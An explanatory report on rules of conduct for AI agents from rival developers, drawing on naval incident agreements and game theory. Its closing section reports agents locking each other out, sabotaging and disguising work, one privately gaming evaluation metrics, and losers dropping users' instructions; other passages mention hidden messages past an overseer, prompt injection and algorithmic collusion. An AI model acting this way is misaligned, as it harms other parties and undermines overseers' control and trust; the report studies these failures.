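# Rules of conduct between AI agents built by rival developers

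## When agents from rival developers meet

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox or a payment account, with little supervision. Competing companies now send such agents onto the same websites, markets and networks. Ships that share a strait follow common rules about who gives way, what to signal and whom to tell after a collision, but agents that share a website have no equivalent. In 2025 three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) called for a "social contract" for AI agents. They noted that no framework then required or even enabled rival laboratories to test how their agents behave together. Getting competitors to adopt rules, and to follow them even when they would gain by breaking them, will probably be harder than drafting them.

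### Agents and the organisations behind them

The developer is the company or state body that trains the model an agent runs on. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use. The principal is the person or organisation whose instructions the agent should follow. An encounter is any occasion when the actions of agents serving different principals affect one another. Two agents that try to book the last seat on a flight have an encounter even if they exchange no messages and neither detects the other.

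Booking a hotel room can involve principals, deployers and developers. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), an IT company's account of its own demonstration, describes a traveller's agent that compares rooms and haggles over the price with the hotel's agent. If a small engineering firm books the room for an employee, the firm is the principal. The travel company that supplies the booking assistant is the deployer, and it rents the underlying model from an AI laboratory, the developer. The hotel is the principal of its own agent. That makes four organisations, or six if the hotel hires its agent from a software vendor that rents a model from a second laboratory.

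Suppose the firm's assistant reserves twenty rooms and cancels seventeen the night before. The hotel has a complaint, but it isn't obvious who should receive it. The firm gave the instruction, the travel company set up the assistant, and the laboratory trained the model that selected this way to carry it out.

### Where agents already meet

The most public disputes involve online shops. Meta's personal assistant Muse passed 500,000 users in its first week, according to The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about*. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon blocked Muse from shopping on its site in September 2026, after asking Meta to remove the site from the assistant. Muse also gets stuck on the site of Walmart, one of Meta's retail partners, on checks meant to stop other automated traffic, as Engadget's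 *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* describes. In these cases, the visiting agent mostly encounters a filter backed by a legal department, and only sometimes another agent.

Agents have begun to bargain directly with each other in markets. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* describes a December 2025 trial in which 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let agents running on its Claude models buy and sell goods for them. Agents also meet in shared code repositories, where programmers merge their work. One team's coding agent can rewrite a file while another team's agent is still building on the old version.

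The largest gathering so far took place on Moltbook, a Reddit-style message board that opened on 28 January 2026, where only agents could participate and humans could watch. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, a program for building personal assistants on models such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, according to The Hans India's *Meta Acquires AI-Only Social Platform Moltbook to Boost Agentic AI Ambitions*. Models from rival developers could therefore answer one another in the same threads.

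Moltbook claimed about 2.8 million registered agents by the time Meta bought it in March, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. But *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) traced over 4 million posts and 19 million comments to only about 185,000 active agents. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that only about 17,000 people were behind an early count of 1.5 million accounts, or nearly ninety agents each. Much of the content that alarmed people, such as threads in which agents seemed to plot against their owners, appears to have followed human prompting, so Moltbook is weak evidence of how agents behave without human direction.

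Moltbook, a message board for AI agents, is evidence of how exposed agents are to one another. An analysis cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found language urging readers to act in 18.4% of posts. For an agent, this can amount to prompt injection, which is text planted where an agent will read it to make it follow someone else's instructions. The agents also worked outside the board as personal assistants and coding agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). An instruction picked up in a thread could therefore, in principle, affect somebody's files. A badly configured database also let anyone take an agent's access key and post in its name.

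### Talking and behaving

Getting agents to exchange messages was the easy part of Moltbook. A communication protocol is a technical standard for how agents find each other and exchange messages, but it doesn't settle how they should behave. That is the role of a conduct protocol, a set of shared rules for what agents may do to one another and what they do when their goals clash.

While a group of founders and investors ate dinner in New York in September 2026, 14 of their agents met in an online chatroom. The host, an investor named Dorothy Chang, gave the agents thirty minutes, banned links, and allowed them to share only information that their owners had cleared, The Indian Express reports. Her rules governed how the agents behaved over the chat software that carried their messages, and she could enforce them because the chatroom was hers.

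The open web has no such host. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents roaming the internet for their users do not form a society, however often they interact, when they use improvised channels and have no common norms or way to resolve disputes. Developers have begun to address this separately. Anthropic is consulting law firms about "negotiating norms" for its agents, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays the *Financial Times*. But norms that one developer writes for its own agents do not bind another developer's agents.

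### Two games

Whether both sides would keep a shared rule depends on what each gains by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters much.

Two delivery robots from different companies meet in a corridor, and each must keep right or keep left.

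| | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps right** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps left** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination game. Either side works, as long as both robots choose the same one. If each picks at random, they block each other half the time and average 1 apiece. Once the rule "keep right" is published, a robot that expects the other to follow it gets 2 by following it and 0 by deviating, so the rule needs no enforcement. But both robots must share the rule, because following it is the better choice only if the other robot is more than 50% likely to follow it too.

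*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an experiment with two language models trained on different driving conventions. One learned the American convention of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without the special training. The experiment was small and the models are old, but stronger models could fail the same way, because each convention works when everyone follows it and the failures came from combining the two.

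Hammond and colleagues also give an everyday example of the opposite case. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, then cancel all but one when its user decides. A rule could allow only one reservation per dinner.

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks the rule** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and publishing the rule doesn't change the payoffs. A does better by breaking the rule whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B keeps the rule, and 1 instead of 0 if B breaks it. The same holds for B, so both hoard tables and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the rule.

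Repetition can change the answer. Suppose that after each encounter there is a chance *d* that the same two agents meet again, and that each keeps the rule until it notices a breach by the other, after which it breaks the rule for good. A breach gains 2 on the spot (5 in place of 3). If the other side notices, it costs 2 in every later encounter (1 in place of 3), and the expected number of later encounters is *d*/(1 − *d*). With a probability *q* that the other side notices, keeping the rule pays when

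2*q* × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which is the same as *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

An even chance of meeting again is enough to keep agents honest if every breach is discovered. If only one in four is discovered, the chance has to be 80%. If none is discovered, the prospect of meeting again will not keep them honest.

Between agents, *q* may well be low. The diner who loses out sees a full restaurant and can't tell whether it is simply popular. In Anthropic's trial, some employees had a stronger model bargaining for them than others did, and nobody told them which they had. The stronger model sold the same item for $3.64 more on average, yet the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 out of 7, Clubic reports. No one broke a rule in the trial, but the people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Even when someone notices a breach, that does little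 good without attribution, which means establishing which agent acted and who developed and deployed it. An operator with ninety accounts can abandon one that has a bad reputation and return under another.

Real encounters mix the two games. Hammond and colleagues judge that in virtually all strategic interactions of interest, the parties' aims overlap without being the same. Suppose the engineering firm would pay up to €150 for its room and the hotel would accept €120. Both prefer any price in between to no deal, so they have a reason to coordinate, but they disagree over which price, which gives them a reason to cheat. In this setting, a rule that fixes the format of an offer will largely enforce itself, but a rule against inventing a cheaper offer from the hotel next door will not.

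### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures in encounters between agents by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents fail despite having the same goal, as the two driving models did. According to the report, much of this should fade as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another, except where there is no time to exchange messages.

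The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome between agents with partly different goals that could have been better for some party and worse for none. Examples include a war and a hotel room that stays empty because each agent held out for a better price. Making agents more capable does not remove the cause, because each side still has private information and a reason to protect it, and whoever demands more runs a greater risk of getting nothing. SIPRI's researchers describe a more serious scenario, in which one state's attacking cyber agent and another's defending agent each learn that aggression works, and together they escalate in a way that neither government ordered.

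Collusion is cooperation that other people have good reason not to want. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues summarise research showing that margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which they take as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. They infer this from margins, but the inference is troubling because software can produce such a result without any manager intending it.

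A rule meant to prevent one of these failures can make another more likely. The easiest way to prevent miscoordination is for one agent to announce its next move and the others to adapt to it. This is courteous among robots in a corridor, but petrol stations that do it with tomorrow's prices are running a cartel. Two stations in a price war face the same payoffs as the players in the restaurant game, but motorists gain when the stations fail to cooperate, and the payoff table leaves out that gain. A rule of restraint between agents therefore has to take account of people outside the encounter.

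Forbidding agents to talk privately makes collusion harder, but it also makes it harder for them to predict each other's next move. Open communication doesn't guarantee honesty either. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 slipped a hidden message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time. An agent that can bind itself to retaliate may deter a breach, but it can also use that power for extortion.

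### The parts of a conduct protocol

*A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) takes shipping as a model. Ships have transponders that identify them, the law of the sea, and procedures for avoiding collisions. Rival navies have such arrangements too, including one that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. A conduct protocol for agents would need four parts: recognition, rules, warning and review, and reasons to comply.

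Recognition means working out whether the other party is an agent, whose agent it is, and whether it follows the same rules. Even the corridor game depends on recognition. In its terms, Amazon asks visiting agents to identify themselves with a line of text in their requests, but Muse doesn't send one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. The article adds that the line proves little, since nobody checks it.

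When agents from rival developers meet, the rules determine who gives way, what an agent may take from a shared resource, what it may not do to another agent, and when it must stop and ask a human.

Warning and review deal with incidents, meaning encounters or unauthorised actions that harm another party or nearly do. One side needs a direct line to reach the other quickly. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, might have used one when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. After an incident, someone has to find out what happened. In the restaurant game, warning and review raise *q*.

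If each breach were certain to bring a penalty that cut the agent's payoff by more than 2, the agent would do better to keep the one-table rule whatever the other agent did. Amazon can impose a penalty on its own platform by shutting Muse out. It is much less clear who could impose one on a platform that neither company owns.

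## How navies avoid incidents, and the plans to extend their rules to uncrewed craft

Nobody owns the high seas, so nobody can shut a badly behaved navy out of them. Even so, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules of conduct in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), while each was preparing to fight the other. Fifty years later, the US Navy was still collecting evidence for the yearly meeting at which the two sides discuss breaches. INCSEA has since become a model for proposals about uncrewed military craft.

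### Why both navies wanted rules

Until about 1960, most dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and for a time across it, to take photographs and record electronic signals. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) cites a count of more than 200 American airmen lost in these incidents. The Soviet navy played a smaller part because it rarely went far from its own coast.

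In the 1960s, incidents between U.S. and Soviet forces shifted to the sea. The historian David Winkler, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, attributes this to the build-up of the Soviet fleet under Admiral Sergei Gorshkov after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Ships bumped one another, aircraft passed close by, and both sides made threatening movements. After a series of incidents in the Sea of Japan, the United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970.

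Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason the Soviets changed their minds. An incident in the air usually involved a few planes in a known place, with controllers on the ground directing the pilots. At sea, large groups of warships could come close together, and a collision between two of them could draw in the rest before anyone in Moscow or Washington heard of it. The Soviet exercise Okean 70, with more than 200 vessels, showed how crowded an encounter could become. A Soviet interpreter at the talks said privately that his admirals also worried about their own young captains, some of whom lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill for such work.

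By then the Soviet navy was also vulnerable to harassment. Its intelligence ships worked off both American coasts, where American crews could treat them as badly as Soviet crews treated American ships. Relations between the two governments were improving as well. Winkler adds that the growing Soviet merchant fleet needed protection, and that dealing directly with the US Navy gave Soviet admirals prestige at home, where they competed with the other services for money.

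Naval staff negotiated the agreement. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, they needed only two nine-day sessions and kept the talks away from political attention. Gorshkov and the US Secretary of the Navy, John Warner, signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit there.

### What the agreement requires

The agreement starts from the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, the traffic rules for ships of all kinds. As quoted by Ross, it requires commanders to "observe strictly the letter and spirit" of these rules. The COLREGs were written for ships passing each other, and the U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to its own commanders, explains that they do not fully account for surveillance, in which one ship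 deliberately follows another. For military aircraft meeting ships or other aircraft, no internationally recognised rules existed.

The working clauses fill those gaps. The Federation of American Scientists summarises them in a short list, and most of them address things that crews had been doing to each other.

Ships must stay out of the other side's formations. Warships often travel in groups at set distances from one another, and a ship that cuts through a group forces the others to turn or slow down, which may make them collide. Formations must also avoid manoeuvring where traffic is heavy.

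A ship may watch the other side's ships, but it has to stay far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" them. The clause sets no distance in metres. The required distance depends on speed, weather and what the other ship is doing, so the commander has to judge it, and the two navies can dispute that judgement afterwards.

Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side, because the target cannot tell a crew that is practising from one that is about to fire. They also may not launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine searchlights onto the bridge, where the light would blind the people steering. Pilots must approach with great caution, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military ships.

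A separate clause covers signals. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) quotes its purpose as "signalling operations and intentions", so that each captain knows what the other is doing and plans to do next. The navies took most of the vocabulary from the International Code of Signals and added a small code of their own in 1974. Before using the extra code, a sailor sends the group "YV1" to tell the other ship which codebook to open. Crews use flags by day, flashing lights at night, and the radio in poor visibility or when a collision is close. The radio call signs are "U.S. Warship" and "Russian Warship", so a captain can hail a ship whose name he does not know.

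Each side also gives notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, and tells surface vessels when submarines are exercising nearby. When something goes wrong, the two sides exchange information through their naval attachés, the officers who represent each navy at its embassy in the other's capital. Delegations meet once a year to review how the agreement is working.

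The rules cover submarines only when they are on the surface. They protect commercial ships chartered by the US military from harassment, but those ships don't have to use the special signals and carry no marks showing whom they work for. The agreement is a confidence-building measure, which means it lowers the risk of rivals misreading each other but does not limit the size or weapons of either fleet.

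### What happens after a breach

The 2008 instruction sets out how the US Navy should handle a violation. If a Russian ship swings its guns towards an American destroyer, for example, the destroyer's commander should promptly send a message giving the position, course and speed of both ships and the signals they exchanged. He should not wait to gather evidence, because naval headquarters needs the message to raise the matter with the Russian attaché while it is fresh. The instruction states that this exchange with the attaché is not a diplomatic protest, which would go through a separate diplomatic channel.

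A detailed report follows within fifteen working days, with a chronology, charts that reconstruct both ships' movements, and pictures. The instruction calls video by far the most convincing evidence and advises crews to include part of their own ship in the foreground for perspective. A ship's wake is also useful because it shows where the ship came from. For a complaint about guns, the pictures have to show the weapons moving. Crews report alleged American violations in the same way, and fleet commanders keep the evidence until after the next annual review.

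*We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how this procedure almost broke down in 1980. The Soviet army had invaded Afghanistan the previous December. In April the US Navy sent the USS Harlan County to watch an anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea, and it accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days. Two more incidents followed. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May.

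M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser at the Pentagon, argued against postponing the review because the Soviets could then claim that the United States had breached the accord and had to renegotiate it. Cifrino also argued that the review existed to seek redress for violations, and there were eight incidents to discuss. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish social programme outside the capital. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. When they came to Washington the next year, their hosts took them to the Smithsonian and a home and garden centre in Virginia, whereas on their previous visit to the United States they had toured New York and Newport.

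According to Navy Secretary John Lehman, the reviews changed behaviour on both sides. He told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped." The Soviets complained about how American fighters joined up with their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

The formula from the restaurant game helps explain why this could work. Fleets that shadow each other all year are almost certain to meet again, and their crews carry cameras. If crews notice four breaches in five, keeping the rules is the better choice once the chance of another meeting reaches 56%. But the game's permanent retaliation would have been disastrous at sea, where a nervous captain or a gust of wind can cause what looks like a provocation. The attaché's telephone call and the yearly meeting gave the navies a milder response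 that they could use many times without losing the agreement.

### How far the agreement reduced incidents

In 1985 Lehman said the number of incidents was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s." He gave no figures, but his praise is somewhat more credible because he was not keen on concessions to Moscow. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, also concludes that collisions and near-collisions became fewer and less severe but did not end, citing Sean Lynn-Jones's 1985 article "A Quiet Success for Arms Control".

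The agreement doesn't explain the whole decline. Redden and Saunders describe a marked drop in incidents at sea from late 1968 through 1969, before negotiations began, and attribute it partly to American statements of concern. Incidents then rose again with Okean 70, so comparing the years after 1972 with 1970 shows a larger improvement than comparing them with 1969. Better relations between the governments in the early 1970s could also have reduced incidents without a treaty.

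Better relations do not explain Lehman's remarks, however, since he made them in some of the worst years of the Cold War. They also do not explain why particular practices stopped after a particular complaint. The agreement probably deserves a good share of the credit, but there is no sound way to put a percentage on it.

A fall in reported incidents is good evidence of better behaviour only if crews have reported incidents in the same way throughout. In March 2022 the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information*, a message to the whole fleet, warned that commands were underreporting incidents with Russia, which weakened the American position at the annual consultations, and told them to report doubtful cases. An encounter that officers rate as "safe and professional" under one set of criteria can still violate INCSEA, and a simulated attack from beyond visual range cannot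 be filmed. A new duty to report can also raise the count while behaviour improves.

Other countries copied the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* reports that twelve NATO members concluded such agreements with Moscow.

### Disputes over rights

On 12 February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron in the Black Sea, off Crimea. The American ships were crossing the Soviet territorial sea to assert the right of innocent passage, which under maritime law lets ships pass through a state's coastal waters if they do not threaten it. Moscow denied that foreign warships had this right there. When the same American ships made a similar passage in March 1986, the Soviets protested but did not ram them.

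The Americans had a legal reason to go back. Aceves explains that the US programme of such voyages rests on the theory that a state may lose its rights if it does not consistently object to claims it regards as excessive. If American ships had stayed away, they would have helped to create new customary law. The Soviet side could reason in much the same way about letting them through. Avoiding the encounter would have kept the crews safe but weakened each side's legal claim.

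CNAS lists such Soviet "shouldering" among its examples of agreements that states broke once they became inconvenient. The example is slightly unfair, because INCSEA covers only waters outside the territorial sea. In 1989 the two militaries used INCSEA as the model for an Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which does apply within national territory. It covers hazardous use of lasers, interference with command networks, and entry into the other side's territory by mistake or in distress. It still does not cover deliberate entry to make a legal point, as in the Black Sea.

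Encounters between China and the United States show the same limit more clearly. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and the two militaries suspended contacts for more than a year. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the USNS Impeccable, a survey ship, about 75 miles south of Hainan, and a crewman on a trawler tried to snag the ship's towed sonar with a grappling hook. Redden and Saunders point out that the two countries already had traffic rules, a voluntary code and a bilateral forum for maritime safety. They conclude that the rules at sea were adequate and that China chose not to follow them in certain places.

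Those places lie in China's exclusive economic zone, which ordinarily extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States considers surveillance there lawful and routine, while China considers it hostile. Redden and Saunders interpret the dangerous manoeuvres as what the economist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which China raises the risk of an accident so that the United States will decide the missions are not worth it. A rule that made these encounters safe would take away China's means of pressure. Yet the same two navies were cooperative and professional when they met on anti-piracy patrols in the Gulf of Aden, far from any disputed zone. Their seamanship and rules were the same there, but neither side wanted the other to leave.

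### The Pacific code of 2014

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, or CUES, is the better-known attempt to spread such rules beyond two rivals. The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a regular meeting of the region's navies, adopted it in 2014. Twenty-one countries joined at the time, including China, the United States, Japan, Russia, Vietnam and the Philippines. Like INCSEA, CUES relies on the existing collision rules and on established signals and radio frequencies. It also discourages airmen from making "unfriendly physical gestures" at each other.

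The 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea replaced a version more than a decade older, called the Code for Unalerted Encounters at Sea. China opposed earlier drafts because they referred to a possible legal status, and the 2014 text is not legally binding. It also has no equivalent of the review used in bilateral agreements. Redden and Saunders note that in a 2003 supplement, the Western Pacific Naval Symposium had refused to arbitrate disputes over incidents or over the use of the code. If a captain ignored the code, the victim's government had to raise the matter with the captain's government on its own.

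CUES covers navies but not coast guards. That is a serious gap in the western Pacific, where much of the harassment has come from fishery patrols and other civilian agencies. It also does not apply in territorial waters, and many of the region's worst disputes are over which country the waters belong to. CNAS expects that after an incident near Taiwan or in the South China Sea, the Chinese side will probably believe it happened in Chinese space, regardless of international law. The two sides could then disagree about whether the code applied before they discussed what their ships did.

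The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) has had an uneven record since 2014. The American and Chinese navies practised its procedures together in the Gulf of Aden that December. When the USS Fort Worth met several Chinese warships in the South China Sea during a 2015 deployment, the encounters were "professional". CNAS lists worse cases from later years, including a near-collision in 2018 and a close pass in the Taiwan Strait in June 2023. It treats them as breaches of the COLREGs that a US–China memorandum on maritime safety should have prevented. The memorandum cites CUES for guidance on behaviour. The many uneventful meetings attract less attention than the dangerous ones, so a list of known incidents is a poor guide to the rate of compliance. The list does suggest that compliance is weakest near contested coasts.

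Some people want a full INCSEA between China and the United States. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against this because the rules already exist, a Cold War-style agreement would damage the relationship, and China's conduct towards its neighbours does not suggest that it would comply. Experience in the Gulf of Aden supports the claim that the rules already exist, at least for ships.

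A binding annual review might still add something CUES lacks, if both sides kept attending when relations were bad. CNAS doubts they would, because as of early 2024 Beijing seemed to treat military contacts as a reward for friendlier American behaviour and had often rebuffed attempts to restore them. Cifrino argued in 1980 that a surge in violations made the annual meeting more necessary.

### Extending the rules to uncrewed craft

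All these arrangements assume a crew. The COLREGs call for a lookout, which an uncrewed boat cannot post, and several of the agreements cover only craft with people on board. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of CNAS proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on INCSEA, for military craft that act without direct human control. When a drone swerves at a ship, the captain can't tell whether an officer ordered the move, a sensor failed or the software made a poor choice, and may respond as if the move was ordered.

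The 2024 CNAS report covers rules for uncrewed craft in more detail for the United States and China. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who wrote it, argues that such rules are more likely to succeed if each side can check from outside whether the other is following them, and he sorts the possible rules on that basis.

| An outsider can check | An outsider can't readily check |
|---|---|
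| Position, speed and altitude | Whether software or a remote pilot is in control |
| Lights, markings and visible weapons | What the craft will do if someone attacks or crowds it |
| Voice warnings and position broadcasts | Which state owns or controls the craft |
| Day-to-day behaviour around others | Whether a company operates it on a state's behalf |

The right-hand column contains most of what a worried captain would want to know. A rule can still require a drone to keep its distance and show its lights, and a camera will record whether it did. But a rule that depended on why the drone acted as it did would lead to accusations that nobody could settle.

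CNAS recommends that the United States and allies that have adopted CUES start by publicly declaring how their uncrewed craft will behave. Small amendments would follow through existing talks with China, and eventually a fuller agreement. Both sides would then provide radio frequencies on which crewed ships can reach uncrewed ones, and would avoid blinding the other side's navigation sensors or cutting its control links. CNAS also proposes a way for a craft to show that its operators have lost control of it. A ship that cannot manoeuvre already shows a similar signal, two red lights, one above the other.

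The fuller agreement would also ban nuclear weapons from uncrewed craft, although CNAS itself says their presence is hard to verify. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time. This would make the rules easier to accept, but a side could then drop them when they were most needed.

CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested the options in a tabletop exercise, in which experts play the governments in an invented crisis. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, set six years in the future. China moves into disputed waters and airspace, the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support the Philippines, and both sides deploy large numbers of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke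 them.

Shugart's argument is practical. The US Navy would give up little, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way in any case, and careful craft would have fewer accidents even among reckless ones, as careful drivers do. This reasoning applies to accidents, but predictable courtesy could make matters worse against a rival who wants the other side to leave, because he knows in advance that the drone will give way. In March 2023 a Russian aircraft harassed an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the drone crashed. CNAS accepts that no confidence-building measure would have been likely to prevent this.

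CNAS expects that in a full-blown crisis one or both sides may set the measures aside. Uncrewed craft are tempting targets for a government that wants to show resolve, because destroying one kills no one. CNAS calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation and thinks it might even be stabilising. The rules would therefore help mainly in ordinary times, by making a crisis less likely to start.

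Rules can limit the damage from a clash even when they fail to prevent it. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border, but their troops still fought deadly clashes there in 2020. They used fists and clubs, and CNAS thinks firearms might have killed more of them. Mutual trust and compliance with the other border agreements have since broken down.

Civilian rule-making has been slow. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the UN body responsible for the COLREGs, planned to issue a voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2025 and to bring a mandatory one into force in 2028. That December it postponed the voluntary code to May 2026 and the mandatory one to 2032. The mandatory code will cover merchant ships, so rules for encounters between rival navies' drones will still require an agreement like the one CNAS proposed.

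### The conditions behind the naval success

INCSEA is one clear success with a few partial imitations, so any account of why it worked involves some judgement. The comparison with China is the most useful evidence, because similar rules produced different results. It points mainly to conditions 1, 2 and 9 below. Each condition comes with a question for AI agents and the organisations behind them.

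1. Both navies feared the same accident. Would a serious incident between agents hurt the developers and deployers on both sides, whoever caused it?

2. Each navy's ships were exposed to the treatment that they gave to others. Do both sides have agents working where the other could obstruct them in return?

3. A crew could tell from a flag, a hull number or a call sign whose ship it had met. Can an agent, or the people who run it, find out who developed and deployed the other agent while the encounter is still going on?

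4. The rules dealt with conduct that the other side could see and record. If an agent broke a rule, would its victim notice, and would it have evidence that a sceptical rival would accept?

5. Sailors already shared traffic rules and a code of signals, and the agreement filled the gaps. Which habits do agents from different developers already have in common?

6. Every ship had a captain who knew the rules and could keep to them under pressure, and superiors who asked questions afterwards. Does the agent still follow the rule when it gets in the way of the task, and does a particular person answer for it when it doesn't?

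7. A complaint reached a named officer quickly, and both sides treated it as a professional matter between navies. Whom would one developer contact about another's agent tonight, and could it do so without starting a lawsuit or a public quarrel?

8. The same two navies kept meeting, at sea and at the yearly review, including the year after Afghanistan. Will the same parties still be dealing with each other in a year, under names that they cannot easily shed?

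9. The agreement did not require either side to give up a legal claim, a mission or a ship. Can both sides keep the proposed rule without giving up something that they value more than safety?

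## What agents do when they meet without shared rules

Most of the experimental evidence on how agents treat one another comes from Anthropic, which has had copies of its Claude models share a server, a queue and a market, and has published what they did. A much larger bargaining competition at MIT also used a single model on both sides of every deal. Tests that mix rival developers' models are rare, although they come closest to the encounters a conduct protocol would govern.

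### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes the most striking case of conflict. Three copies of one model were told to move the backend of a web service from Python to another programming language, but each was given a different target language. Each copy had its own machine, and the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the exercise 120 times for each of several Claude models, with four hours per run. A similar case in real use had given the researchers the idea.

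The program could end up in only one language, so the three sets of orders were bound to conflict, but the agents could not have known this at the start. When their work stopped running, agents on every model soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they retaliated. They locked one another out of the machine, disabled one another's work and disguised their own programs as someone else's. A ship's captain can make a similar mistake about a drone that swerves.

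Anthropic sorted the runs into four kinds by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to stop or found another solution together. The fourth kind was runs that never settled. Mythos 5, one of the most capable models in the test, reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

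The 98% figure somewhat overstates how cooperative Mythos 5 was, because it counts only how runs ended. In some runs, one agent locked the others out before letting them back in and making peace. If the agents belonged to two different companies, the lockout would be an incident whatever they did afterwards. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily more cooperative, since it can also take forceful action faster.

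The truces usually began when an agent worked out that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. The agents then left apologies in the project's files, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

### Tournaments, and what the losers gave up

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents instead invented a contest, agreeing to compare how well the program performed in each language and give the server to the best version. In one run, the agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript conceded gracefully, abandoning their users' instructions.

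The game of chicken fits this situation better than the corridor game or the restaurant game. It is named after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Suppose an agent gets 3 if its own language wins, 1 if another language wins and the program works, and 0 if the fight goes on and nothing works. If its opponent will never yield, the agent does better to yield and get 1 than to keep fighting and get 0. In a fair contest among three agents, each gets (3 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 1.67, on average, compared with 0 in an endless fight. The losers also have some reason to accept the result, because a loser that starts fighting again gets 0 instead of 1 if the winner fights back.

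All of this assumes that the losing agent still gets a payoff of 1. A user who asked for Go probably also wants a service that runs, and might accept Rust as second best. But an agent that takes the order literally gains nothing from a working Rust program, so it has no reason to stop. Anthropic warns against reading orders this literally, and it attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

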